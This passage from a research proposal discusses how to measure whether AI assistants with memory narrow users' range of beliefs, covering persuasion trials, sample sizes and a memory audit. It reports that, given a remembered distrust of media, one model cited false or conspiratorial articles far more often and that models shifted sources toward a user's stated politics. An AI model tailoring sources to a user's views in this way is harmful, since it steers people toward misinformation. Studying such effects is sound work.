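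### Why the gap is only a lower bound

Suppose Ana would end up at 35 after the case for the tram and at 15 after the case against it. She could reach both beliefs, so her range is at least 20 points wide. The researchers see only one of these outcomes for Ana, but random assignment lets them estimate the average difference for her group. The group's average range must be at least that wide, and it could be much wider, because a second conversation or a different argument might take people further. People who move away from the case they hear also reduce the average difference, even if their own ranges are wide.

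The bound applies to a particular assistant only if its users could get a case from it as strong as the one in the trial. If Ana's assistant never makes a good case for the tram, she can reach 35 in the trial but perhaps not at home.

Comparing two groups requires more caution because the measurements give only lower bounds. In the table, the average range is at least 16 points for people with no assistant and at least 14 for those with an ordinary one. The second group's true average could still be 60. A smaller gap shows that one conversation moves people less, which could be an early sign of lock-in, but it doesn't prove that their range is narrower. Curmei and colleagues could prove a restriction for recommenders by calculating an upper bound, but no such calculation exists for beliefs.

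Openness to persuasion also differs from the ability to explore. In the trial, people are given a strong case that they may never have thought to look for. Ben might find the case for the tram convincing every time he hears it but never ask for it himself. Chloe might regularly look up the other side even though she distrusts anyone who tries to persuade her.

A third branch in the final stage could measure exploration. People in this branch would get 20 minutes with their group's own tool to find the best arguments against their current view, instead of hearing a case. If people who received the opposing case moved 10 points and people who had to find it moved 4, the tool or their searching skills would account for much of the difference. This branch would show only what people can do when asked, but the records of the weekly tasks would show how often they looked for the other side unprompted.

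### How many people it would take

Take the simplest version, with two groups and two directions. Each of the four combinations contains a quarter of the N participants. If we measure beliefs in standard deviations, each of the four averages has a variance of 4/N, and the difference between the two gaps has a variance of 16/N. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, d must be 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 + 0.84). This gives

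N = 16 × 2.8² × (1 − R²) ÷ d²,

where R² is the share of the variation in final beliefs that people's earlier answers explain.

| Difference between the gaps | Earlier answers explain nothing | Earlier answers explain three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 50,200 people | 12,500 people |
| 0.1 SD | 12,500 people | 3,100 people |
| 0.2 SD | 3,100 people | 800 people |
| 0.28 SD | 1,600 people | 400 people |

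Comparing the average beliefs of two groups would take only a quarter as many people, which may be one reason researchers rarely compare gaps.

Assuming three quarters is realistic if researchers ask about the topic often enough. Velez and colleagues asked about basic income up to six times before their treatment began, and their margins of error imply that earlier answers and other background information explained roughly that much. Researchers can also adjust each group's gap for what people believed just before the final conversation, because they assign the direction after measuring those beliefs.

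If the two cases together left people 0.6 SD apart, a difference of 0.1 SD would be a sixth of that gap. The warnings Orchinik and Rand tested reduced persuasion by about 46%, which would be 0.28 SD here. A trial of 400 people could therefore detect a change as large as a short warning causes, but detecting smaller effects would take thousands of people.

The four groups together would need about 6,300 people to finish the study, or about 8,400 with a correction for making three comparisons, one between each tool and no assistant. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million registered voters by email and got 2,566 completed final surveys, about one for every 1,900 invitations. At that rate, getting 6,300 people would take about 12 million invitations, roughly the number of voters with a usable email address in the three states where they recruited. Paid survey panels would be easier to recruit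 from but less representative. Testing each person on several unrelated topics, with a separate random direction for each topic, would also reduce the number of people needed, although a series of persuasive conversations might tire them or make them wary.

### Auditing the assistant with and without memory

The trial measures how people respond. To find out what the assistant offers them, researchers can compare the answers it gives simulated users with its memory on and off, which costs much less than the trial.

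*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) provides a good template. Hagar tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, every model could search the same fixed set of ten articles. Each question came either alone or after one of nine short "memories" about the user. He repeated every combination ten times, which gave 3,000 answers. He paired each answer given with a memory with one given without, matching the model, question and order of search results. To test whether the differences could be due to chance, he randomly swapped the "memory" and "no memory" labels within these pairs 100,000 times.

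| What the model "remembered" | Change in the sources it cited |
|---|---|
| The user likes a named publisher | 33 to 39 more answers in 100 had that publisher among the first three sources |
| The user is a Republican | One left-leaning source gave way to a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers |
| The user is a Democrat | No clear change |
| The user distrusts mainstream media and has a theory about election integrity | A similar shift to the right, and 6 more answers in 100 cited a false or conspiratorial article |
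| The user keeps a houseplant on their desk | No detectable change |

Models differed widely in how often they cited false or conspiratorial articles, which the average does not show. With the distrust memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited such an article in 54% of its answers, up from 24%, while the OpenAI models never did. A model can cite an article without endorsing it, but the citation still exposes the user to the article.

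Hagar measured which sources a model chooses by default. An audit of answer range would instead record the positions an assistant presents. It would send each simulated user's assistant three kinds of message: a plain question, a request for the strongest case against the user's view, and a request for an argument the assistant had not yet given. If memory changed only the answers to plain questions, some positions would be less likely to appear, but users could still get them by asking. If memory also weakened or removed the opposing case when the user asked for it, the answer range would have shrunk.

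Running 117 dialogues for each user and kind of message would find nearly every position that comes up at least 5% of the time, by the sampling formula given earlier. Detecting a fall in a position's frequency from 10% to 5% would take about 430 answers with memory and 430 without. The audit should also check whether the arguments are sound. Kirsten and colleagues count only valid answers in their measure of diversity, so an assistant can't score well by making things up.

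Hagar used his own software, so his results may not carry over to commercial products. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* notes that OpenAI's help pages don't explain how ChatGPT selects what to remember from past chats, so outsiders can't reproduce its memory exactly. They can instead open real accounts, build up a history in each, then ask the test questions, but this is slower and gives them less control.

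The trial could also improve the audit, because the weekly tasks would supply thousands of messages from real users. With the participants' permission, auditors could replay these messages to assistants with and without a memory of the user.

### Obstacles in practice

Dropout is most damaging when it differs between groups. In Velez and colleagues' trial, 81% of each group answered the final survey. Akbulut and colleagues lost 9.75% of their participants over five days, with no clear difference between groups. But everyone in both studies had a chatbot. People assigned to go without an assistant for eight weeks have less reason to stay, and if the most enthusiastic AI users quit, those who remain will no longer be comparable with the other groups. Offering the no-assistant group free access to an assistant after the trial might persuade more of them to finish.

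Many people also use more than one assistant. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* lists this among the main risks to its proposed six-month experiment. Suppose 30% of the no-assistant group use one anyway, and 20% of the assistant group never use theirs. The groups then differ in assistant use by only half as much as intended, so a true effect of 0.1 SD looks like 0.05 SD, and detecting it takes four times as many people. Akbulut and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for participants' use of other AI systems, but this adjustment can introduce bias because the group a person is in can affect how much they use other systems.

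Velez and colleagues made switching to their platform easier by inviting people to bring a file of instructions and preferences from their usual assistant. In the proposed trial, such a file would give the memory group a realistic history from the first day. The ordinary assistant would have to ignore the file, because otherwise both groups would have a form of memory.

Companies often update their models, sometimes without announcing it. Hagar's software can run its tests in random order, which makes an update unlikely to affect one condition more than another. It also records which model the provider reports having used. In a trial, an update on a single day would affect both assistant groups equally but not the search group. Researchers could avoid updates by running an open-weight model on their own servers, but fewer people use such models. In either case, companies may have replaced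 the model by the time the results appear. Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to screen new models quickly with simulated users and run human experiments only when a result looks unusual. This would be risky for measuring range, because simulated people have often changed their minds more readily than real ones.

The trial also needs to link weeks of conversations to one person's beliefs, which even a company with all the logs may be unable to do. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, could analyse only single conversations because of privacy restrictions. Researchers who run their own platform can ask for permission to link the data, as Velez and colleagues did. The six-month proposal would protect privacy by storing only the topic of each query, but researchers couldn't tell from the topic "trams" whether Ben asked for the other side's arguments. A program could label each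 message as favouring, opposing or neutral towards the user's view and then delete the text. Researchers could check the labels using full conversations from a smaller group who agreed to share them.

The consent form can change the result. Velez and colleagues told participants at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, and ethics committees would probably expect the same here. This warning may make people more wary and shrink the gap in every group. If all groups read the same warning, comparing them is still fair, but the gaps would underestimate how far people can move in everyday life.

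Researchers would also be deliberately pushing thousands of people's opinions in a direction chosen at random. They should avoid questions on which participants are about to vote, and let people withdraw their data after learning what the trial was for, as Akbulut and colleagues did. After the final ratings, everyone should hear the case for the opposite side. If participants then rated the claim again, researchers would have each person's belief after each case, although the order of the cases would affect the result.
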